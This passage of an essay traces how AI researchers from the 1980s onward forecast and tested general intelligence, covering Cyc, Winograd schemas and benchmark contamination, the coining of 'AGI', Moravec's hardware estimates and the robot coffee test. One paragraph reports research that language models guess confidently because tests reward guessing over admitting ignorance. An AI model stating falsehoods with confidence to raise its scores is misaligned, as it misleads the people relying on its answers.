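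Reddy was more lenient about his textbook challenge. In 1988 he had asked for a machine that could read a chapter of a first-year college text, in physics or accounting for example, and answer the questions at the end. In 2019 he counted the challenge as met because Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, had scored 90.7% on New York's eighth-grade science exam. Those questions were multiple choice, had no diagrams, and were meant for 13-year-olds. Aristo also drew on a large store of text, whereas Reddy's original challenge was to learn from a particular chapter.

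Aristo's progress hinted at how later systems would improve. Methods that looked up relevant sentences scored 58.1%, and adding specialized reasoning programs raised the score to 72.2%. The rest of the gain came from language models, which nobody had designed for science exams.

A current language model can read a physics chapter and answer the questions, but it could probably answer them without the chapter, so the test no longer shows whether the model learned from it. Gemini's translations using a Kalamang grammar book are better evidence of learning, because the model had seen hardly any of the language before. Reddy also wanted a machine that could learn to assemble a food processor by watching a person do it. That remains much harder. Robots can learn assembly tasks, but developers usually have to guide them through many examples or let them practice.

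Reddy's last challenge was a small set of machine tools that could make about 95% of the parts for a factory from local materials and assemble it on site, perhaps in space. No one has built anything like it, and *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges*, a review of Reddy's list in the same magazine that published his address, concludes that self-replicating systems still need breakthroughs. The nearest thing may be RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath that in 2008 printed the plastic parts for a copy of itself. People supplied the motors, rods and electronics, and assembled the copy. Meeting the challenge would never have been good evidence of general intelligence, since bacteria copy themselves and people can't build a factory alone.

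### The accident-avoiding car

Reddy noted in 1988 that more than 40,000 people a year died in car accidents in the United States. He thought a device using sonar, lasers and cameras could prevent 80% to 90% of fatal accidents and add less than a tenth to the price of a car. It would need better computer vision, ways of combining different sensors, and chips that could perform over a billion operations a second.

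In 2019 Reddy said the problem had been solved in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a race across the Nevada desert organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the previous year's race, no vehicle had covered even eight of the roughly 140 miles. The 2005 result was an advance, but the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, so finishing it was poor evidence that a car could avoid accidents on a public road.

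Waymo's driverless taxis are a much better test. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. The figure falls within Reddy's range, but his target concerned deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every hundred million miles, so even 270 million miles are too few to compare deaths reliably. Waymo's cars also aren't the cheap device he had in mind. Automatic emergency braking, now common in new cars, is closer to it, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found that it roughly halves rear-end crashes.

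A machine can be safer than people on average and still misunderstand a situation that most people would find obvious. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A new driver who had never seen a rolling police roadblock would probably work out what it was for. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week.

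Waymo uses general-purpose methods, with neural networks similar to those in language models, but its taxis can only drive, and only where the company has prepared the service. Safe driving turned out not to require a machine that could also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a letter.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of why some achievements came much later than others. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but could not yet match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, because people had assumed that whatever is hard for an adult would also be hard for a machine.

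Moravec, like Brooks, explained this by evolution. Seeing and moving are far older than abstract reasoning, and they now work so well that people don't notice using them. Abstract reasoning is so recent that Moravec thought people were not very good at it. Chess feels harder than picking a cup out of a crowded sink because players are aware of the effort chess takes, but not of the work their brains do to find and grasp the cup.

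The paradox describes the period up to about 2010 well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, eight years before any car could finish the desert race, and it still needed a person to move its pieces. Since about 2010 the order has been less consistent. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, six years before AI systems proved the most famous conjectures in mathematics. If reasoning always came before perception, the proofs would have come first.

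Chess and advanced mathematics both require reasoning, but a chess program can search a small set of legal moves, while a mathematician has to think of ideas that appear on no list. Language models acquired much of that ability by training on text, which is plentiful. Data on how hard to grip a wet plate is scarce, which may explain why robots only recently began to tidy unfamiliar kitchens. Tasks also differ in how much mistakes matter. A system can fail at a proof a thousand times before it produces one that the proof checker Lean accepts, but a self-driving taxi has to get nearly every turn right the first time.

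### Music and the Lovelace test

Simon and Newell's forecast about music is the hardest to settle. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two in his style, one by the music professor Steve Larson and one by a program that the composer David Cope had written. The audience thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. A year earlier, Hofstadter had said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. If the Oregon result is a sign of aesthetic value, the forecast came true thirty years late, but a critic can reply that the program recombined patterns from Bach's own works and that Bach deserves the credit.

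This dispute goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought surprise was too easy to achieve, and they proposed a stricter test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if it produces something through a repeatable process, not a hardware fault, and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

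It is hard to decide what counts as an explanation. Anthropic's engineers know how they trained Claude, and they could in principle list every multiplication behind an answer. If that counts, no program can ever pass. If they must instead say why Claude had a particular idea, they usually can't, so nearly everything it writes would pass, including its mistakes. The result also depends on what the designers know, so the same machine could pass one year and fail the next, for the same work, because researchers had found a better way to examine it.

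The test doesn't require the product to be good, either. In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a version, Lovelace 2.0, that drops the explanation condition. A judge asks for a story, a picture or another creative work that meets certain requirements, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. If the machine succeeds, the judge makes the next request harder. Any current chatbot can write the cat story, but how far it gets after that depends largely on how demanding the judge is.

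## Was mastering language expected to require general intelligence?

Many researchers thought that no narrow program could translate or converse well. In the 1980s Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for such problems, by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in computer science. A fast method for solving any one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all the others. Erik Mueller used Montalvo's term in a 1987 dissertation about a program that daydreamed, and explained that anyone who could solve one AI problem could solve all the others. FOLDOC's *AI-complete* (1995), an entry in an online dictionary of computing, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, or in other words, one that is "just too hard".

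The analogy between AI-completeness and NP-completeness was loose. Mathematicians have proved that any NP-complete problem can be converted into any other, but nobody has shown how to turn a perfect translation program into one that can plan a wedding. AI-completeness was an informal judgment that some tasks draw on almost everything a person knows.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that translation requires knowledge of the world, using the sentence "The box was in the pen." A French translator has to choose between *stylo*, a writing pen, and *parc*, a playpen, and grammar and a dictionary aren't enough to decide. The translator also has to know that a thing must be smaller than whatever it is inside, and that most boxes are bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Size isn't enough to translate "The ink was in the pen," because a bottle of ink would fit in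 a playpen, so the translator has to know that ink is usually kept in writing pens. The translator also has to follow the plot, since in a story about a spy who hides tiny boxes in fountain pens, the box would be in a *stylo*. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he thought the idea of giving it one was absurd.

Conversation adds the problem of intentions. A guest who remarks that it is cold in here may want somebody to close the window.

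### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, who had written the mathematical discovery program AM, started Cyc, a project to give a machine this kind of knowledge by hand. It was the most ambitious attempt to build the common-sense database that McCarthy had wanted. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) explained the reasoning behind it. Expert systems did well because they contained a great deal of specific knowledge, but they failed outside their subjects. For example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People cope better with unfamiliar problems because they can fall back on general knowledge or draw an analogy. An engineer with a strange faulty circuit might turn the device off and on, or look for leaks and breaks, as in plumbing.

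Lenat's team worked through an encyclopedia one sentence at a time, looking less for the facts it contained than for what its writers had assumed every reader already knew. For example, a reader who learns that a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal can infer that coke and ore are both worth less than the metal, which no writer would bother to state. The team then generalized this into the rule that the products of a commercial process are worth more than what goes into it.

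Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that full common sense would take about a million entries, based partly on Minsky's guess that people store four lasting memories an hour over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. They thought Cyc would take about $50 million and 200 person-years of work over a decade. It would then have enough knowledge to learn faster by reading than people could teach it by hand, and after perhaps another decade it would have "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". They described the evidence for this timetable as only suggestive. Lenat (1995) later recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun with little chance of success but saw no alternative.

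Cyc never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered its commercial launch by the company Lucid. At the time, Lenat still argued that machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge, and that skill at chess or Go was very different from holding long conversations that affect decisions about human life. By the time he died in 2023, chatbots with almost no hand-coded knowledge were already holding such conversations, and Cyc had taken roughly 2,000 person-years, ten times the original estimate.

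Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge to use language well, but wrong about how it would acquire that knowledge. One of the shortcuts they dismissed as wishful thinking was "If only our neural net were big enough." They also argued that a program that knows very little can't learn a lot quickly. Language models start with almost no knowledge, and they do learn slowly in one sense, since they need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but computers became fast enough that this didn't matter.

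### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought a project like Cyc would fail however much money it had. In 1992 he reissued his 1972 critique of AI, *What Computers Can't Do*, as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction that discussed Cyc at length. Dreyfus argued that common sense is mostly skill, and that skill is not a collection of facts. People who know what a gift is also know how to give one: when to bring it, how much to spend, and when it would embarrass the recipient. Nobody learns this as a list of rules, and any list would have exceptions.

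Writing down more facts also makes it harder to find the ones that matter. Someone who sees rain through the window thinks of an umbrella and ignores the other things they know about water. A program could use rules about which facts are relevant, but it would then need more rules to decide when those rules apply, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out to them.

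Cyc's history supports Dreyfus's argument against writing common sense down as facts. Language models are harder to reconcile with the rest of his view. He had more hope for neural networks than for Cyc because they could learn from examples without rules, but he expected a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalize as people do. Language models have neither, yet they give sensible advice about gifts, even if they learned it secondhand from people who have both.

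### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of common sense for computer programs. He based it on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 book *Understanding Natural Language*: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

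Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one sentence and too small in the other. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for writing them. The two sentences may differ in only one or two words, and the change must reverse what the pronoun refers to. Pairs don't count if a simpler clue gives away the answer. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. So is one about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

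The program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick that ignores the key word, such as always picking the nearest noun, will be right only half the time. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposed this as an alternative to the Turing test, without the deception or the judges. Good schemas proved hard to write. Davis could produce about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences.

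The first contest took place in New York in July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the sponsor offered $25,000 to a program that scored at least 90% in both rounds and came within five points of human performance. The first round had sixty pronoun problems, mostly from published writing. One used a line from a children's book in which a donkey wished a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". People got more than 90% right. The six programs scored between 32% and 58%, so the organizers never held the second round. Most entrants gave their programs only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, which didn't help with new ones. The organizers offered the contest again in 2018, but it never ran a second time, and the sponsor later withdrew the prize.

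Language models solved the problem within a few years. The simplest method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and choose the version that the model rates as more probable. In 2018 a system of this kind scored 64% on the 273 sentences. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, reached 72.5% in May 2019 by giving a model extra training on pronouns. That November another group reached 90.1% by training a model on a new collection of about 40,000 similar sentences. People had scored 92% on about half of the original set. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88% without special training for the task.

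Kocijan's co-authors on *Defeat* include Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge. *Defeat* concludes that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a 2011 email, predicting that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. *Defeat* also concludes that it was a mistake to assume a machine would have to resolve pronouns the way people do.

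They are right about the systems of 2019, which had specialized training for this one kind of puzzle. Their case is weaker against later models. One researcher had suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers, and the systems that first solved the schemas often couldn't pick out the correct explanation. A current chatbot can explain at length why a large trophy won't fit in a suitcase, though that example is so famous that the explanation could have come almost straight from the training data.

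### Leaked answers and word associations

Many of the test sentences were in the models' training data. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found 58% of them in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text.

Some of the sentences also contained the clues that Levesque had tried to exclude. Reviewers found that a program could solve 37 of the 273 by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for less obvious clues by deleting both candidates, so that the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". No one could answer that sensibly, but a trained model still chose correctly 61% of the time. They also proposed giving credit only when a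 model gets both sentences of a pair right. This scoring reduced the model's result on the full sentences from 90% to 79%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Models without special training for the task did no better than chance on a stricter version, though they were much smaller than the models behind today's chatbots.

The obvious remedy was a larger and cleaner test. One such test, WinoGrande, supplied the 40,000 sentences used for training in 2019. Paid online workers wrote them, and an algorithm filtered out many with telltale associations. People scored 94% on WinoGrande. The best model scored 79% at first, but within about two years a model had passed 91%. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the sentences still broke Levesque's rules. In one, the reader must decide whether a man with anxiety or a man with bipolar disorder had "terrible nerves recently".

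Gevers and colleagues checked for memorization by rewording the sentences. The largest model they tested, Llama 2 70B from 2023, saw its score fall from 88% to 66% on a sample from the original challenge. Its score also fell from 79% to 70% on WinoGrande questions whose answers had never been public, so memorized answers can't fully explain the drops. The researchers suspect that some of the decline came from a change in how they calculated the score, which they made because the rewording moved the blank to the end of each sentence.

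Studies of exam questions have found a similar pattern. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with a statement that none of the other answers was right. Models' accuracy fell by an average of 57% on a public exam and 50% on a private one. Since the private exam was much less likely to be in the training data, most of the fall probably came from models picking familiar answers instead of ruling out wrong ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions lowered six models' accuracy most in law and ethics, two of the subjects whose questions had leaked most widely onto the web.

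*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models that do well on Winograd schemas with older programs built only to work out what pronouns refer to. The older programs do worse on the schemas but better on certain pronouns from real texts. A test made up only of hard cases can therefore be a poor guide to how well a system handles easy ones.

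### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Translation is the clearest evidence that a narrow system can do useful work on a supposedly AI-complete problem. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to a neural network that could only translate. By the company's own measure, it made about 60% fewer errors than the old system on several major language pairs. A believer in AI-completeness can reply that the claim was about translating as well as a skilled person, and that such systems still mistranslated sentences like Bar-Hillel's. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a critic can treat any remaining mistake as proof that the machine hasn't mastered the task.

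Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who told Musser that predicting text takes knowledge of the world, also suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task. He meant that a machine that masters language can do much more as a result, because people can ask it to do almost anything and it can call on other programs where it is weak. He thinks the first large language models were already AGI by this standard. Researchers of the 1980s expected a machine to need general intelligence, or most of it, before it could use language well, whereas Agüera y Arcas thinks training on language produces that generality.

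The history of language models gives him a good deal of support. Training on text enabled GPT-3 to translate, summarize and write simple programs without separate training for each task. However, its reasoning was much weaker than its prose, and it often failed at multiplication that a child could do on paper. Later models became good at mathematics partly because developers trained them further on problems whose answers a computer could check.

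A different objection comes from neuroscience. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do math, play chess and compose music. In 2005 the psychologist Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer reliably tell from the grammar of a sentence whether a man had killed a lion or a lion had killed the man. All three could still solve sums in which the order of the numbers and the position of the brackets mattered. Language and calculation must therefore rely on at least partly separate systems in the adult brain.

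This shows that a person can reason without language. Varley's patients therefore don't refute AI-completeness, the claim that mastering language requires reasoning, but they do make it more plausible that a machine could have one ability without the other. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. Even if he is right, the better test is whether fluent models reliably have the other abilities.

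Language models have shown common sense only unevenly. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that most people find easy, includes one about a cook who keeps adding ice cubes to a frying pan in which an egg is cooking. Test-takers are given several numbers and must say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because the cubes melt, but many models did the arithmetic instead. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42% on the test in 2024, compared with 84% for a small group of people. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76%. In February 2026 people online began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash fifty meters away to wash their car, and several well-known models recommended walking.

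Scores on SimpleBench rose quickly, which suggests that these failures are not a permanent limit. But the failures still count against the idea that fluency guarantees common sense, since all these models wrote excellent English. They also fit Kocijan and colleagues' observation that AI tends to have more trouble reasoning about a pot knocked off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious.

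Fluent models have also been poor at recognizing what they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing improves a model's score. OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half, getting 22% right and 26% wrong. The two models wrote equally fluently, but o4-mini was much more likely to state a falsehood with confidence.

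## Who coined the term AGI, and what kind of machine did they expect?

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on nanotechnology. At the time, nanotechnology often meant tiny machines that would build products molecule by molecule and copy themselves. Gubrud (1997) argued that a country with such machines could build a vast arsenal in days, which would put its rivals under pressure to strike first. He thought advanced AI could create the same danger even if the tiny machines never worked. People had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars, whereas an automated war machine would follow orders without delay.

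Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The systems didn't have to be conscious or have any ability that their work didn't require.

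Gubrud was worried about arms races, so it made sense for him to define AGI by whether it could replace people. OpenAI's charter did much the same in 2018, but Gubrud's "essentially any phase" of operations is a stricter standard than the charter's "most" valuable work. The condition about complexity and speed is the weakest part of Gubrud's definition. There is no agreed way to compare the complexity of a brain with that of a program, and a simpler machine that could run a factory would be just as important.

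Gubrud's forecast has held up well. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence. Current models fit that description, since they can prove famous theorems but give bad advice about a car wash. He also pointed out that a factory could copy a trained machine without educating each copy for twenty years. Current models have the general knowledge he asked for, but they can't yet replace people in every phase of industry, especially in physical work.

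### A title for a book

Gubrud's term did not catch on, and other researchers coined it again about five years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who had worked together at Webmind, were editing a book about machines that could think at least as broadly as people. Their working title was "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he knew this was too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. The title implied that other AI wasn't real, including some of Goertzel's own work, such as applying machine learning to genetic data.

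The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what came to be called AGI. Goertzel disliked the term because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who had built programs like Deep Blue, and because Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about minds.

Goertzel credits "artificial general intelligence" to Shane Legg, another former Webmind employee. He was less certain in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI*, where he said that either Legg or the entrepreneur Peter Voss coined it, and that both might think they did. The name alluded to the g factor, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Another contributor, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. McCarthy had used the same phrase in 1971. The others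 worried about how Americans would pronounce "GAI". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only after the book came out.

Goertzel never much liked the term AGI, because "artificial" suggested a tool, no real system is completely general, and nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is. But people with a technical background understood the term immediately.

The contributors wrote most of the chapters in 2002 and 2003, but Springer didn't publish the book until November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. In the preface, the editors said they were giving a name to a body of work that had never had one. Researchers interested in AGI held a workshop in 2006 and began regular conferences in 2008. In the preface to the workshop's proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that the "AGI Winter" was thawing.

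The subject was still somewhat disreputable. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that people treated building AGI like building a perpetual motion machine. Legg took the term to DeepMind, which he founded with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. According to an article carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco that August and hesitated before saying "AGI" as he told the audience he would discuss approaches to building it.

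Pennachin and Goertzel presented AGI as the original goal of the AI field, which most researchers had given up because it was so hard. They defined it as a program that can solve complex problems in many different domains and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A tester can check whether a program solves many kinds of problem, but not whether it has worries of its own. Their definition apparently excludes a machine with no feelings that runs factories on command, which Gubrud would have accepted, and perhaps also a chatbot that does nothing until somebody types. But they were not consistent about this, because later in the chapter they approved of definitions that don't refer to a system's insides, on the grounds that intelligence is "about what, not how".

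### Moravec's hardware estimates

Many people who expected AGI in the early twenty-first century were counting on faster computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been estimating since the 1970s how fast a computer must be to match a brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec disagreed because the laboratory's computer could not do even simple vision in real time.

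Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* scaled up by the number of nerve cells instead of volume and arrived at 10 trillion.

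To check his estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec calculated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer running at 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth over a third or a thousandth. His brain estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina, which he chose partly because it is well understood.

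Moravec predicted that computers with this much power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He was nearly right. In 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, at $1,999. It can do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second but is less flexible than the general-purpose computers he had in mind.

Moravec was wrong about who would pay for the first attempts. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones already existed. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. A company can justify spending that much because it can run many copies of the finished model for millions of customers. In the same paper, Moravec imagined large computers at a factory learning from large training sets and the results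 being copied into many robots, but he didn't apply this idea to his argument about cost.

The hardware estimate is also a poor guide to how much computation learning takes. A computer as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain would perform about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in twenty years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, more than 300 times as many, and GPT-4 still lacked many of the abilities of a twenty-year-old. Either Moravec's figure is too low, or present training methods use computation much less efficiently than a child does.

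Moravec expected robots to develop from the bottom up, roughly as animals had. In an online discussion of the paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he wrote that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". Language models have done surprisingly well with a similar approach, learning from text that is largely a product of conscious thought. But a network trained on trillions of words can pick up patterns the writers never noticed, whereas Newell's generation wrote down rules they already knew.

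### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought human-level AI would be a brief stage on the way to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers that were "awake" and more intelligent than people, large networks "waking up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

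Vinge's argument built on one from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better one, and each new machine could repeat the process faster. Vinge called the result a singularity because he thought nobody could predict what would happen after it. He also distinguished a mind that is only faster than a person's from one that is better in kind, and suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

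Vinge's deadline is still a few years away, but the machines built so far differ from those he described. He expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers responsible, and he imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been "catatonic". Language models have instead improved in public over several years, becoming superhuman at some tasks while remaining unreliable at others.

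The self-improvement Vinge predicted has begun, though people still direct it. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to write and improve programs, had sped up one of the operations used to train Gemini by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. Such gains could build on each other, but a 1% saving is far from the runaway improvement he described.

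Vinge also thought that helping people think would be easier than building a separate artificial mind. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Many people now use language models in roughly this way, consulting them while they work.

### A learner that improves itself

Pennachin and Goertzel expected an AGI to become intelligent mainly through its own experience. They wanted it to solve problems in any domain, as a person can, and to combine this general ability with special skills in some domains. They also wanted it to learn from its surroundings, from other systems and from teachers, and to get better at new kinds of problems as it encountered more of them. The publisher's description of their book calls this "autonomous, self-reflective, self-improving, commonsensical intelligence". One contributor,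 Jürgen Schmidhuber, designed a program called a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would improve its performance.

Companies now do much of the work that these designs left to the machine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's 2026 model to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining on text, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model when it succeeds at practice tasks), and alignment (work meant to make it behave as intended). OpenAI then runs many copies of the finished model at once. If one copy works out how to fix a customer's program, the others don't learn the solution unless somebody saves it where they can read it or uses it in later training.

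Today's models are therefore closer to Pennachin and Goertzel's machine in the range of problems they can solve than in how they improve with experience.

Pennachin and Goertzel listed eight families of approaches, admitted that none had been very successful, and wrote that AGI might eventually come from "methods totally unrelated to those described here". Neural networks were on the list, but had inspired fewer direct attempts at AGI than some of the others. The editors also doubted that solving narrow problems one at a time would add up to general intelligence, a doubt that proved correct for chess programs but not for text prediction.

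### The 2012 roadmap

In October 2009 a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee to agree on a route to AGI. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) set the goal of building systems with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans. They thought this range was practically impossible to measure in detail because people's abilities vary so much. They adopted Nilsson's proposal for a teachable system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, and looked for milestones towards it.

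Adams and colleagues required, among other things, that a system take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did not qualify. Adapting it to insurance or call-center work would have taken so much reprogramming that they compared it to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Language models do better, since a user can give them a new task in a sentence. But Adams and colleagues also required continual learning over a long existence, which present models lack.

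They arranged the milestones by the stages of child development, from babies learning to reach, grasp and find hidden objects, to schoolchildren learning to classify and calculate, to adolescents learning to reason about hypothetical events. Language models did not develop in this order. The milestones included learning unfamiliar video games, completing preschool, understanding stories and making coffee in a stranger's house. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, notes that the organizers had hoped for more than a series of milestones.

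### The coffee test

Wozniak's coffee test, which Gunz (2026) dates to 2007 in *The robot coffee test*, began as a prediction that robots would fail. In an interview quoted on the blog Charcoal Design, Wozniak said that each robot would master a single skill and that none would ever make a cup of coffee. He was later more hopeful and, according to Assembly Magazine, challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup.

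Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a procedure. The robot arrives at the home of someone unconnected with the experiment and explains why it has come. It must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. They thought this was hard enough to serve as a Turing test for robots.

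The task is hard because the house is unfamiliar. MIT Technology Review's *What regular Joes think about the one-armed robot baristas invading San Francisco* (2018) describes three robots that served coffee from behind glass. Each was an arm that carried cups to and from an ordinary coffee machine, always in the same place, so it didn't have to find or work out anything.

Robots have since become much more adaptable. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a 2025 robot that can make coffee in a busy kitchen and adjust to what happens around it. *AI-Powered Caffeine Machine* explains that a language model interprets the person's request and helps control the robot's seven-jointed arm. But the arm can't enter a house and find the kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robots had already cleaned unfamiliar kitchens when the company reported in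 November 2025 that one had made espresso drinks on a professional machine for thirteen hours. That robot's training had included practice on the task.

These robots have shown several of the necessary skills separately, but nobody has reported one that passes the whole test. Gunz, an investor, wrote in July 2026 that the median expert forecast for a robot passing a strict version was 2034, but did not name the survey. That version, which many people would fail, requires making coffee in three unfamiliar places without a mistake.

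Passing would be good evidence that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar place, but it wouldn't show that the robot could learn chemistry or write a contract. Failing wouldn't show a lack of general intelligence either, since a paralyzed person might be unable to make coffee but could explain exactly how.

### The robot college student

Goertzel proposed a broader test in 2012, in which a robot must enroll at a university, take the same classes as the human students and earn a degree. The degree requires several years of work across many subjects, so a program built for one exam would not be enough.

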